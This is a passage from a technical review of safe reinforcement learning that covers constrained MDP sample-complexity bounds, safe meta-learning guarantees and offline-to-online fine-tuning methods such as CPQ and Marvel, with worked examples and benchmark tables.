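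Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max(h(s), V(s′))

Here h(s) is positive if state s is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise. V(s′) is the value of the next state if the robot takes its safest action there, according to the most pessimistic dynamics model. Because of the maximum, a crash several steps ahead raises the value of every earlier state from which the robot can't avoid it.

With PROCO, FISOR kept its normalised cost within the safety threshold of 1 on 15 of the 17 tasks, though a policy within that threshold could still commit some violations. Its average normalised cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, and its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. PROCO also raised the number of safe tasks from two to eight for one other offline method and from one to 12 for another.

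The method still needs unsafe examples, however. For each task, the researchers kept 100 unsafe samples to check the generated cost function, and asked the language model for another version if the function missed any. Safety was poor when they left out the checks on the cost function. The dynamics models are another weak point because they must predict motion near hazards that the logged trajectories avoid. On the navigation tasks, where motion was harder to model, longer simulated runs made the final policies less safe.

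Other recent methods need less information about safety, but they still need some. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from a limited number of recordings labelled undesirable and a large number of unlabelled ones. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) trains only on transitions that avoid unsafe states. A policy cloned from such data can still give some probability to behaviour outside it, so the method uses the clone to keep the learner near the data but does not rely on it to act safely.

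### What learning from scratch would take

Theory indicates roughly how many episodes a learner needs if it starts with no data. Most results cover tabular problems, which are small enough to list every state and action. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Each step has a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1. The learner must find a policy whose return is within ε of the best feasible policy's. Relaxed feasibility allows the final policy to exceed the cost limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility doesn't allow it to exceed the limit at all.

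Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for a learner with a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, reached comparable figures for a learner that has to play through whole episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is:

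relaxed: S·A·H³ / ε²

strict: S·A·H⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

The new quantity ζ is the Slater constant, the gap between the cost limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Slater's condition requires this gap to be greater than zero, so that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit.

The strict version is harder because the learner must aim below the limit by a margin Δ to cover its errors in estimating cost. It can do this by running the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes and the best feasible policy in the rest. Each episode with the safest policy loses at most H of return, so the average loss is at most ΔH/ζ. Keeping that loss within ε requires Δ to be at most εζ/H, so the learner must estimate cost to within εζ/H instead of ε. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which gives the extra factor of H²/ζ².

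In a tiny problem with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, with ε and ζ set to 1, a tenth of the largest possible return or cost, the relaxed version takes about 40,000 episodes and the strict version about 4 million. Halving the Slater constant raises the strict figure to 16 million. Even with ε and ζ both at 5, a very undemanding target, the figures are 1,600 and 6,400. These are orders of magnitude for the hardest problems of that size. A particular problem may be much easier, but a robot with a camera faces vastly more than ten states. The dependence on the Slater constant also appears in tasks that run indefinitely, for which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a lower bound with the same factor of 1/(ε²ζ²).

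All of these figures are for learners that need not be safe while they learn. Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried, so they look safer than the evidence warrants and it tries them more often. This speeds up learning, but safe exploration requires erring toward overestimating those costs.

### When every episode must be safe

A learner needs some prior knowledge if every policy it uses must be feasible, including the first. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that a learner that knows a strictly safe policy can, with high probability, stay within the expected-cost limit throughout learning. If such a policy exists but the learner doesn't know it, their guarantee only bounds the total violation.

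Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, likewise assume a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and below the limit. Their algorithm, DOPE+, adds a penalty to its estimate of each action's cost:

√(ln(HSAK/δ) / N)

N is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state at that step, K is the total number of episodes, and δ sets the confidence level. A second penalty covers uncertainty about where the action leads. In the ten-state problem, with a million episodes and δ = 0.01, the first penalty is about 5 for an action tried once or never, although no action can cost more than 1. It falls to 0.1 after about 2,400 tries. A new policy must stay within the cost limit even with both penalties included. The earlier algorithm *DOPE* (2021) begins by running only the baseline.

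The further the baseline's average cost is below the safety limit, the more the learner can experiment. Suppose the limit is 2, the baseline costs 1 on average, and an untested policy might cost as much as 10. The learner can run the untested policy in one episode out of nine, chosen at random, and keep its expected cost at or below 2, though a single episode may cost 10. If the baseline costs 1.9, the share drops to one in 81, and if it costs 2, the learner cannot run the untested policy.

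With ξ as this margin, Yu and colleagues' bound on the total return lost during learning implies that about S²AH⁵/(ε²ξ²) episodes are enough, which is 40 million for the ten-state problem when ε and ξ are both 1. The figure rises from 4 million because S² replaces S, which may reflect the method of proof more than any extra episodes that safe exploration really needs. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) lists lower bounds for safe exploration as a topic for future work. That paper's method doesn't build a model of the environment, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states. But Ni and Kamgarpour put its sample requirement at the 22nd power of the effective horizon (the number of future steps that matter), which would be about 10²² samples for a horizon of ten.

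The assumption of a known baseline is a serious obstacle for few-shot adaptation. The pretrained policy π₀ is the natural baseline, but nobody knows its expected cost in M′, and measuring it takes the same risky trials.

### What can replace trials

A learner with ten episodes therefore has to get most of its evidence about safety from prior knowledge. That knowledge is an assumption about the new environment, and if it is wrong, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

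The simplest kind is a physical limit on the worst case. In the Hoeffding example, suppose a speed limiter or a softer gripper halves the largest possible cost of an episode from 100 to 50. Ten zero-cost episodes then bound the mean cost at 19.4, just under the cost limit, which would otherwise take 28 more zero-cost episodes. An engineer can also restrict the actions directly. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use a dataset and knowledge of which states are safe and unsafe to block actions that they cannot show to be safe with high probability. In their experiments, this shield improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

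Some theoretical work assumes a known safe action in every state, or that safety varies smoothly, so that a safe result in one state is evidence about neighbouring states. A simulator or a learned dynamics model can show the learner accidents that it must not have in reality, provided the model is accurate where accidents happen. Old trials can also count if someone can justify treating the new environment as no more dangerous than the old one, but that assumption is in doubt when the obstacles have changed. If it holds, ten new clean episodes added to 290 earlier ones would lower the violation bound to 1%.

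A learner can also draw on experience with related tasks. If the new task closely resembles one that the learner has already practised in simulation, the learner only has to work out which one. The number of episodes this takes depends on how varied the tasks are, not on the number of states and actions.

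## Guarantees for adapting across a family of tasks

A learner that has practised on related tasks may need fewer trials on a new one. To prove anything about this, researchers assume a family of tasks. For the robot arm, the family could be all the tables it might work at, where the obstacles differ and the arm's joints vary slightly. Each task is a separate CMDP with the same states and actions, but the rewards, costs and dynamics can differ. The learner trains on tasks drawn at random from a distribution D and then must adapt to another task.

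The guarantees differ mainly in when they hold. The weakest limits the average violation across many tasks, for only the final policy in each. The strongest covers every policy the learner runs while adapting to a single unknown task, but it requires much more from the training stage.

### On average over tasks, after adaptation

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023) gave what they call the first provable guarantees for safe meta-learning in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the learner runs CRPO, an existing algorithm for a single CMDP, on each. CRPO checks the policy's costs before every update. If all of them are within their limits, it updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise it updates the policy to reduce one of the costs that is too high. A second algorithm, the meta-learner, chooses CRPO's starting policy and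 step size and revises both after each task.

The starting policy matters because of a bound on CRPO's errors. After M updates with step size α, the lost return and the excess cost are each at most

2K/(αM) + αB

K measures how much the task's best policy differs from the starting policy, using KL divergence averaged over the states that the best policy visits. B is a constant that grows with the number of states and actions and with the horizon. Larger steps shrink the first term and enlarge the second. With the best step size, the total after M updates is proportional to √(K/M), so a starting policy with a quarter of the K reaches the same bound in a quarter of the updates.

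No single starting policy can be close to the best policy of every task. Let K̄ be the smallest average K that any one starting policy can achieve across T tasks. In the simplest version of the result, the lost return and the violation, each averaged over the tasks, are at most proportional to

√(log T / T + K̄) / √M

The log T / T term comes from having to find a good starting policy, and it falls from 0.046 after 100 tasks to 0.007 after 1,000. K̄ remains no matter how many tasks the learner has seen, and is zero only if one policy is optimal for all of them. With K̄ at 0.1, going from 100 tasks to 1,000 lowers the square root in the numerator only from 0.38 to 0.33. This version assumes that the learner finds out each task's best policy after the task ends. The main theorem instead uses the policy that CRPO found and an estimate, based on that task's data, of how often that policy visits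 each state. It adds a term for the errors this introduces.

As a safety guarantee, this is weak in three ways. The violations are signed, so one task that exceeds its limit by 5 and five tasks that stay below theirs by 1 average out to zero. The bound also covers only the policy that CRPO returns at the end. Earlier policies can break the limit, because CRPO starts lowering a cost only once it is too high. Finally, the starting policy must give every action some minimum probability, including unsafe actions such as swinging the arm into an obstacle. Otherwise, K would be infinite for a task whose best policy uses an action that the starting policy never takes.

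*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2024) guarantees safety on each individual task rather than on average across tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that this guarantee, too, covers only the adapted policy and not the exploration that leads to it.

### At every update, if the task is known

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, prove what they call anytime safety, meaning that every policy in the sequence of updates stays within the cost limit. They show that if the current policy is safe on the new task, the next one is also safe and earns at least as much return. The first policy must therefore be safe on every task in the family, so training enforces this as a constraint while maximising the policy's return after one update.

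Each update has a closed form, which means that a formula gives the new policy directly, without a long series of small gradient steps. With a single cost, it is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp( (A(s, a) − u · A_c(s, a)) / η )

A(s, a) is the action's advantage in return over the policy's usual behaviour in that state, A_c(s, a) is the same quantity for cost, u is a Lagrange multiplier, and a larger η keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Suppose the arm is equally likely to reach straight across the table or to go around. Reaching straight has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 1, while going around has −0.5 and −1. With η at 1, the probability of reaching straight rises to 73% if u is 0 and falls to 27% if u is 1. The learner solves for u before it runs the new policy, whereas the Lagrange multiplier described earlier rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit.

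The designer can trade safety for return by allowing the starting policy to exceed the cost limit by some tolerance. Suppose the limit is 10 and the theorem's error term, which depends on the task distribution and the square of the effective horizon, is 3. With zero tolerance, every adapted policy has a cost of at most 10, but the theorem's comparison of returns is only with the best policy whose cost is at most 7. With a tolerance of 3, the comparison is with the best policy that meets the limit of 10, but the adapted policy's cost may reach 13. With a tolerance of 1, the comparison is with the best policy whose cost is at most 8, and the adapted policy's cost may reach 11.

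The weakest step in this argument is obtaining the advantages. They depend on the new task, so a learner that has just encountered it must estimate them from episodes. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore say that the guarantee assumes the test task is known. The updated policy is within the limit if the advantages are exact. When they are estimated from ten noisy episodes, the formula still produces a policy, but the proof no longer shows that it is safe.

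Xu and Zhu tested the method on six simulated tasks, three with walking or running robots and three with obstacles to avoid. For two of them, they plotted the highest cost across all test tasks for up to 15 updates. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports strict compliance with the limits. It also reports training up to 70% faster and testing up to 50% faster than earlier methods, measured in computing time rather than number of episodes.

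Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) named the method SafeMeta when they used it as a baseline in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, and later comparisons use that name. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, left it out of their comparison, along with the methods of Khattar and colleagues and of Cho and Sun, because they could not get satisfactory performance from any of the three within their interaction budget. They suggested that the methods may need too many samples. This is weak evidence, since researchers promoting a competing method have less reason to tune the old ones. But it is consistent with the theory, which gives the number of updates but not the number of episodes each one needs.

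### At every step on an unknown task

In Ni and Kamgarpour's January 2026 paper, the only information the learner has about the new task is that it comes from D. They write constraints so that positive values are safe. In the notation used so far, a policy's constraint value is c − C(π), which is how far its cost is below the limit.

Training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and has three steps:

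1. The learner samples many tasks and reduces them to a covering set, a shorter list that has a close neighbour for nearly every task in D. Two tasks are neighbours if they differ by at most a small radius r in every reward, cost and transition distribution and in the distribution of starting states. The learner picks the task with the most neighbours, crosses those neighbours off, and repeats until few tasks remain. If the sample is too small to show that the list covers D, it doubles the sample and starts again.
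2. For each task on the list, the learner finds a near-optimal policy and records that policy's return and constraint value. These policies may exceed the limit slightly.
3. The learner finds one policy, π_s, that is feasible with some margin on every task on the list. One way to do this, which Ni and Kamgarpour take from Xu and Zhu, is to keep updating the policy on whichever task it currently violates most.

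In the new environment, the learner takes the policy with the highest recorded return as its candidate. It doesn't know whether this candidate is safe there, so it mixes the candidate with π_s. For each whole episode, it runs the candidate with probability α, which starts at zero, and π_s otherwise.

After each episode, the learner compares its average return and constraint value with those predicted from the training records for this mixture. If chance and the covering radius cannot explain the gap, the new task is not the one this candidate was made for, so the learner discards the candidate, resets α to zero, and starts again with the next candidate. If the values agree for long enough, the learner increases α.

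### How much of the candidate the mixture can hold

Suppose π_s has a constraint value of +0.2 in the new environment, and the candidate's could be as low as −0.3. The mixture then has a constraint value of at least

(1 − α) · 0.2 + α · (−0.3) = 0.2 − 0.5α

This is nonnegative when α ≤ 0.4, so the learner can run the candidate in up to 40% of episodes. If −b is a lower bound for the candidate, the largest safe α is 0.2/(0.2 + b).

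| Lowest constraint value the candidate may have | Largest safe weight on the candidate |
|---|---|
| −10 | 2% |
| −3 | 6% |
| −1 | 17% |
| −0.3 | 40% |
| −0.1 | 67% |
| 0 | 100% |

At first the learner has no evidence about the candidate in this environment. With a discount factor of 0.9 and constraint signals between −1 and 1 per step, the worst possible value is −10. The algorithm is more conservative than the table by about a factor of two, so its first nonzero weight on the candidate is about 1%. If the covering radius is negligible, every later increase multiplies the odds of running the candidate by 1.5, so the weight reaches 37% after ten increases and 97% after 20.

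Evidence about the candidate accumulates slowly when its weight in the mixture is small. If the candidate runs in 1% of episodes, an error of 0.01 in the mixture's average corresponds to an error of 1 in the candidate's value. The algorithm therefore requires a minimum number of episodes before each increase in the weight, and this number grows with the inverse square of the mixture's predicted constraint value. With a margin of 0.2, a planned total of ten million episodes and a confidence parameter of 0.001, the first increase comes after about two million episodes, all of them run with π_s. With a margin of 2, it comes after about 20,000. The algorithm is safe and, in a sense explained next, as efficient as possible, but with these constants it needs far too many episodes to be few-shot.

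### The number of samples

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy run in the new environment is feasible and the final policy is near-optimal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this takes the following number of time steps there:

C(D) / (ε² · ξ² · (1 − γ)⁵)

Here ε is the permitted loss of return, ξ is the safety margin of π_s, and C(D) is the covering number, the smallest number of tasks whose neighbourhoods cover nearly all of D. The bound doesn't include the numbers of states and actions. For the ten-state problem in the previous section, with ε and ξ both at 1, the bound for learning safely from scratch with DOPE+ was about 40 million episodes. With a discount factor of 0.9, which also gives an effective horizon of ten steps, the new bound is about 10,000 episodes for each task in the cover, or 100,000 for a cover of ten tasks.

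The advantage depends on how many tasks the cover needs. The theorem uses a radius of ξ · ε · (1 − γ)³, which is 0.001 here. If the tasks differ in one transition probability, spread evenly over a range of 0.5, the cover needs about 250 tasks and the bound becomes 2.5 million episodes. With two such probabilities, the cover needs about 62,500 tasks and the bound is 625 million episodes, far worse than learning from scratch. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when tasks spread evenly over many dimensions, but they expect it to help when D is concentrated. For a single normally distributed parameter, C(D) is proportional to the standard deviation.

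They also prove a matching lower bound. For some task distributions, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal, feasible final policy with fewer samples, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even for a learner that can test any action in any state of the new task and doesn't have to be safe while it learns. So on these hardest families, safe exploration requires almost no extra samples in the new environment, because training has already supplied π_s.

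### The gridworld test

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm in a 7 × 7 grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal, but noise sometimes sends it in a random direction. Red cells in the third and fifth columns carry a cost of 10, and the discounted expected cost must stay at or below 1.5. The tasks differ only in their noise level, which follows a normal distribution centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. The best route is a shortcut between the red cells when the noise is low, and a longer path along the edge of the grid when it is high.

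The comparison covered ten random test tasks and three other methods: DOPE+, one by Xu and Zhu, and an earlier one by Ni and Kamgarpour that doesn't build a model of the environment. All four started from the same safe policy, and all stayed within the limit. The new algorithm lost about half as much return during learning as the best of the other three.

This family suits the method unusually well. Any policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is feasible at all lower ones, so π_s is the best policy for a noise level of 0.5. The learner measures the distance between two tasks by comparing two numbers, and an exact calculation gives the best policy for each task. None of this holds for a robot with a camera. Ten tasks without a violation are also limited evidence, because by the same calculation as for episodes, they rule out only violation rates above 26% of tasks. An agent within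 the limit may still have entered the red cells, since the limit allows an average of 0.15 discounted steps in them per episode.

### Safe in expectation over the mixture

A feasible mixture can contain an infeasible policy. In the 40% example, each episode has a 40% chance of running a candidate whose expected cost may be 0.3 over the limit, so the chance of running it at least once in ten episodes is 99.4%. The mixture still counts as feasible because its expected cost is averaged over the random choice of policy, including the episodes that run the cautious policy π_s. This averaging is reasonable if a high cost means a few scuffed boxes, but if it means an injury, the cautious episodes do nothing for the person injured.

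Mixing the two policies within an episode would not solve this, because every guarantee described so far limits only an average. Li, Tang and Azizan object to limiting only averages and propose a stricter target, the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. They calculate it from the agent's physical state and its belief about which task it is in.

Suppose there is a 90% probability that the arm's joints are sound and a 10% probability that one is worn. A fast swing past an obstacle is harmless with sound joints but causes a collision with a worn one. The swing has a 90% chance of being safe, so a filter that requires 99% blocks it. If slower movements show that the joints respond normally, the belief shifts and the filter allows the same swing from the same position. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of safety satisfies a consistency condition like the one for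 Q, so a critic can learn it. Their target is stricter than Ni and Kamgarpour's, but their proofs assume exact beliefs. The working algorithm approximates those beliefs with a neural network, and there is no proof that it reaches the target.

### One policy that is safe for every task

The existence of π_s is an assumption, called the simultaneous Slater's condition. It requires a single policy that stays below the limit by at least ξ on every task in the family, whereas the ordinary condition allows each task to have its own strictly safe policy. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task.

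Machines that can safely stop satisfy the condition easily. An arm that stays still touches no obstacles, whatever the layout. Staying still earns zero return, but the algorithm needs π_s only as a safe starting policy. A drone in flight or a two-legged robot can't stay safe by simply stopping, and the right way to keep its balance may depend on a load that its sensors don't measure.

The condition can also fail when each task has a perfectly safe policy of its own. Suppose a corridor forks, with a hazard on the left in half the tasks and on the right in the others, and the agent can't see the hazard. A policy that goes left with probability p hits the hazard in a fraction p of episodes when it is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right, so the higher of the two rates is at least 50% for any p. An agent with memory could try one branch and learn from the result, but the theorem's policies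 choose actions from the current state alone, and the first try would still risk hitting the hazard.

The condition can't hold when the cost limit is zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The method therefore can't enforce a rule that the arm must never touch anything, only one that allows a small average amount of contact.

Widening the family makes the problem harder because it adds tasks to the cover and usually reduces the margin ξ, since π_s has to satisfy more constraints. The margin also sets the covering radius, so a smaller margin requires a finer cover. In the example with one evenly spread transition probability, halving ξ makes the bound eight times larger, with a factor of four from ξ² and a factor of two from the finer cover.

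### Test tasks from the training distribution

All of this assumes that the new task comes from D. If the simulator's designers didn't anticipate the real environment, π_s may be infeasible from the first episode. Under the proof's bound, with a discount factor of 0.9, a difference of d between two tasks can change a policy's constraint value by as much as 190d. A margin of 1 therefore covers differences of only about half a percentage point in the transition probabilities. This is a worst case, and many real differences would matter less, but the guarantee still relies heavily on an accurate simulator.

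The comparison with the training records offers some protection in an environment outside the family, because the measured averages might match none of the predictions and the learner would then eventually discard every candidate. But to get those measurements, it would have to run π_s, whose safety is in doubt. Ni and Kamgarpour list distribution shift as a topic for future work.

A different relaxation is to let the sequence of tasks be partly predictable. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) treats each task as a state and the choice of meta-parameters for the next task as an action, so that reinforcement learning can choose a suitable starting point. This helps when an environment changes in familiar ways, but it doesn't provide evidence about a new kind of environment.

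### A simulator in place of a dataset

Ni and Kamgarpour's training phase is offline in the broader of the word's two senses, since the learner can sample as many tasks as it likes and test any action in any state of each. The proof relies heavily on this access. The guarantee fails with a probability of up to 26δ + 9δ · ln C(D), where δ is a parameter the designer chooses. If ten tasks are enough to cover D, keeping the chance of failure below 5% requires a δ of about 0.001, and the algorithm's first batch would then contain about 48 million simulated tasks. The gridworld needs far fewer because its tasks differ only in a single known number.

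A learner with logs from a single table can't follow this procedure, because it has no other layouts for building a covering set or checking π_s.

Recordings from many environments would come closer. A company with a hundred robots in a hundred warehouses could fit a model of the dynamics to each robot's logs and treat the models as the family. The error in each model would then count as distance between tasks, and it would have to be smaller than the covering radius everywhere, including near hazards that are missing from the logs. None of the theorems covers this case. The meta-learner of Khattar and colleagues comes nearest in one respect, because it uses data left over from earlier tasks and needs no simulator. But the learner produced that data by running CRPO on those tasks, and may have violated constraints in doing so.

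### Guarantees for the old task only

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts from a single trained policy and needs no family of tasks. It also claims provable safety during adaptation, but the guarantee covers the source task, which the policy learned first, rather than the new one.

The method needs a labelling function that marks an action in a given state as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. An engineer can often specify these unsafe actions without a full model of the dynamics. The method lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, then searches for a region of network weights in which the policy's preferred action is safe in every listed state.

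The region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. To certify a box, Anisimov and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each network output from the ranges of the weights. If no unsafe action could score highest in any listed state given these output ranges, every policy in the box is safe on the source task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the new task, and after each step the method moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest limit. For example, if the certified range for a weight is 0.48 to 0.55 and an update moves it to 0.60, the method sets it to 0.55.

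In tests on two small grid environments, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple, policies stayed safe on the source task while they adapted to another. Policies trained with methods that only penalise changes to the weights violated some of the source task's safety constraints after adapting. This matters for a robot that returns to its old workplace, where those constraints still apply.

The certificate covers only what the new environment shares with the old one. If all the old obstacles are still in place and behave as before, the policy's preferred actions continue to avoid them. If the new environment has an additional obstacle, the labels don't include it, and the box may contain policies that collide with it. Staying inside the box could even rule out a safe route around the new obstacle, since that route might need weights outside it. The certificate also applies only to the policy's preferred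 action in each state. A policy in training tries other actions as well, so the certificate would not guarantee safe exploration even on the source task.

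## Simulation experiments that fine-tune in the environment the data came from

A learner that has only logs can't use most of the guarantees above, which rely on a simulator or on a policy known to be safe. Researchers have often tested such learners on an easier problem, where the policy is fine-tuned in the same simulated environment that produced the logs. Rewards, obstacles and dynamics stay the same, so any problems during fine-tuning come from the switch from logged data to live interaction.

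### Training a safe policy on logs

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which Haoran Xu, Xianyuan Zhan and Xiangyu Zhu published in 2022, is a common way to pretrain a safe policy offline. As Chen and colleagues describe it, CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous. A generative network produces actions unlike those in the logs, and the cost critic is the network that minimises

E[(Q_c(s, a) − cost(s, a) − γ · Q_c(s′, a′))²] − ψ · E[Q_c(s, ã)]

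The first term enforces the usual consistency condition on logged actions. The second raises the estimated cost of each unfamiliar action ã, and ψ sets how strongly. The reward critic then ignores any reward that lies beyond an apparently dangerous action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[1{Q_c(s′, a′) < l} · Q(s′, a′)]

The factor 1{…} equals 1 if the estimated cost of the next action is below a threshold l, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises the reward estimate multiplied by the same factor. Suppose the robot arm could save time by reaching over an obstacle, and this movement is harmless but absent from the logs. If CPQ estimates the movement's cost at 30 and the threshold is 20, its reward estimate is multiplied by 0.

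Many comparisons of offline safe methods use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a 2023 benchmark with logs for 38 simulated tasks. In 21 tasks, robots move among hazards or run under a speed limit. Another eight involve running or circling within boundaries, and nine involve driving in traffic. DSRL normalises scores so that a cost of 1 equals the cost limit, and rewards of 0 and 1 equal the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task.

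In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) trained CPQ separately for each of three cost limits. Its average cost over those limits was acceptable on 20 of the 38 tasks. These included all nine driving tasks, but its normalised reward on them was slightly below zero, so the car was probably safe because it hardly drove. On one task where a simulated car has to press buttons, the cost was more than 12 times the limit.

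### Why the pretrained policy resists fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues passed CPQ's policy and critics directly to SAC-Lag, an online algorithm. SAC-Lag trains the policy to maximise Q(s, a) − λ · Q_c(s, a), plus a small bonus for varying its actions. One of their tests was BallCircle, where a ball earns reward for rolling around a circle and incurs cost outside a permitted zone. Episodes last 200 steps and the cost limit is 20.

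The pretrained CPQ policy started with a return of 166 and a cost of 11. After 100 updates of direct fine-tuning, its return had dropped to 55 and its cost to zero, while networks trained from scratch had reached a return of 171 and a cost of 89. After 500 updates, or 1,500 episodes at three per update, the networks trained from scratch did better on both measures, with a return of 242 and a cost of 11, against 177 and 18.5 for the pretrained policy.

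Chen and colleagues trace the excessive caution to the cost critic. Most logged actions have zero cost, so the critic learns to predict almost no cost for familiar actions, while CPQ's penalty raises its estimates for unfamiliar ones. The policy therefore stays close to the logged actions, even when its cost is well below the limit. Fine-tuning does little to correct this, because an agent that overestimates an action's cost avoids the action and gets no new evidence about it.

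The Lagrange multiplier causes a separate problem, because the value that suits offline training may be useless online. BEAR-Lag, another offline method, ended its training on BallCircle with a multiplier of about 1,500, while SAC-Lag needed about 0.65. (CPQ's formulas contain no multiplier, so it has none to pass on.)

Suppose a learner starts online fine-tuning with λ at 1,500 and a dual step size of 0.01. Such a large λ makes the policy extremely cautious, so assume its cost is zero. With a cost limit of 20, each update lowers λ by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so λ takes about 7,500 updates, or 22,500 episodes, to reach 0.65. Chen and colleagues list a step size of 0.0001, which would make this a hundred times slower.

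Starting λ at zero avoids the long descent but gives cost no weight at first. If the policy's cost is 40, λ reaches 0.65 in four updates with a step size of 0.01. With a step size of 0.0001, it takes 325 updates, which means 975 episodes at twice the limit. In their tests, starting at 0.65 kept costs under control, while starting at zero led to large violations. They found 0.65 by experiment and know of no theory that predicts it.

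### Realigning the critics

Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, adds a stage between pretraining and practice called value pre-alignment. It keeps the pretrained policy π₀ fixed and retrains both critics on the logs, without the offline penalties. The target for the reward critic is

r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′) − α · log π₀(a′|s′)]

The cost critic uses the same target, but with cost in place of reward and a smaller α. The logarithm term raises both estimates where the pretrained policy spreads its probability across actions. A higher reward estimate there encourages the agent to explore, and the smaller α keeps the cost estimate more accurate. This stage needs no episodes in the environment.

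To test the result, Chen and colleagues ran the pretrained policy from many starting points and measured the actual returns and costs. They then used rank correlation to compare the order of these values with the critics' ranking. A correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Critic and starting points | BallCircle, before → after | CarRun, before → after |
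|---|---|---|
| Reward, from the logs | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.51 → 0.83 |
| Reward, random | −0.24 → 0.57 | −0.11 → −0.01 |
| Cost, from the logs | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.43 → 0.49 |
| Cost, random | −0.25 → 0.36 | −0.24 → 0.13 |

Seven of the eight correlations were negative before pre-alignment, so the offline critics usually tended to rank in the wrong order. After pre-alignment, their rankings were good for situations in the logs but much weaker for random ones, and in CarRun the rankings for random situations were close to uninformative. A changed environment would contain many such unfamiliar situations.

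Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the critics' error. After K rounds, the error is at most γ^K times the initial error, plus a term for limited data and imperfect networks. With γ at 0.99, the initial error's contribution halves every 69 rounds. The proof assumes that the logs cover everything the pretrained policy does, and the bound applies only to situations that policy visits. In practice, the estimates for unfamiliar actions were too optimistic. Chen and colleagues welcome this because it encourages exploration, but it also removes some of the caution that CPQ added.

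### Adjusting the multiplier faster

More exploration raises the cost, so λ has to respond quickly. Marvel uses a version of Stooke and colleagues' PID controller:

λ_t = max(0, K_p · ē_t + I_t + K_d · D_t)

I_t = max(0, I_{t−1} + K_i · e_t)

Here e_t is the latest episode cost minus the limit, ē_t is a smoothed version of e_t, and D_t is the rise in smoothed cost over the last few updates, or zero if the cost has fallen. The first term reacts immediately to excess cost and disappears when the excess does, while I_t is the ordinary dual update.

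The gains K_p, K_i and K_d set the strength of each term, and Marvel adapts them during training. With C̄ as the recent average cost, c as the limit and σ as the recent spread in cost, the rules are

K_p ← K_p · (1 + 0.05 · (C̄ − c) / C̄)

K_d ← K_d · (1 + 0.05 · σ / C̄)

K_i follows the same rule as K_p. Each gain must stay between a tenth of its starting value and ten times that value. With a limit of 20 and a recent average of 80, K_p grows by 3.75% per update. At an average of 10 it shrinks by 5%, and at an average of 2 by 45%. K_p can never grow by more than 5% per update, so the controller relaxes much faster than it tightens. This prevents overreaction near the limit. But if the environment changed after a long period of low cost, K_p and K_i would be at their lowest just as collisions began. K_d can only grow, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it may need a reset when the environment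 changes.

### Results in ten environments

The tests covered ten DSRL environments with simulated balls, cars, drones, and walking or swimming robots. Each environment had a cost limit of 20. The logs combined DSRL data with data from a random policy. Every method ran with five random seeds. The table gives return and cost for the six main tasks, after 300 episodes for the first four and 2,400 for the other two.

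| Task | Pretrained policy | Marvel | Direct fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 580 / 19 | 55 / 0 | 171 / 89 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3 | 276 / 6 | 346 / 22 | 1,056 / 75 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 331 / 19 | 73 / 71 | 49 / 16 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 538 / 17 | 384 / 64 | 337 / 74 |
| AntCircle | 4 / 39 | 4 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 1,344 / 19 | 1,696 / 181 | 39 / 0 |

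Marvel was within the limit on all six tasks at this point, and its advantage was large in BallCircle and CarCircle. In BallRun, the untrained networks slightly overtook it by the end of training. Marvel made no significant progress in AntRun, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration.

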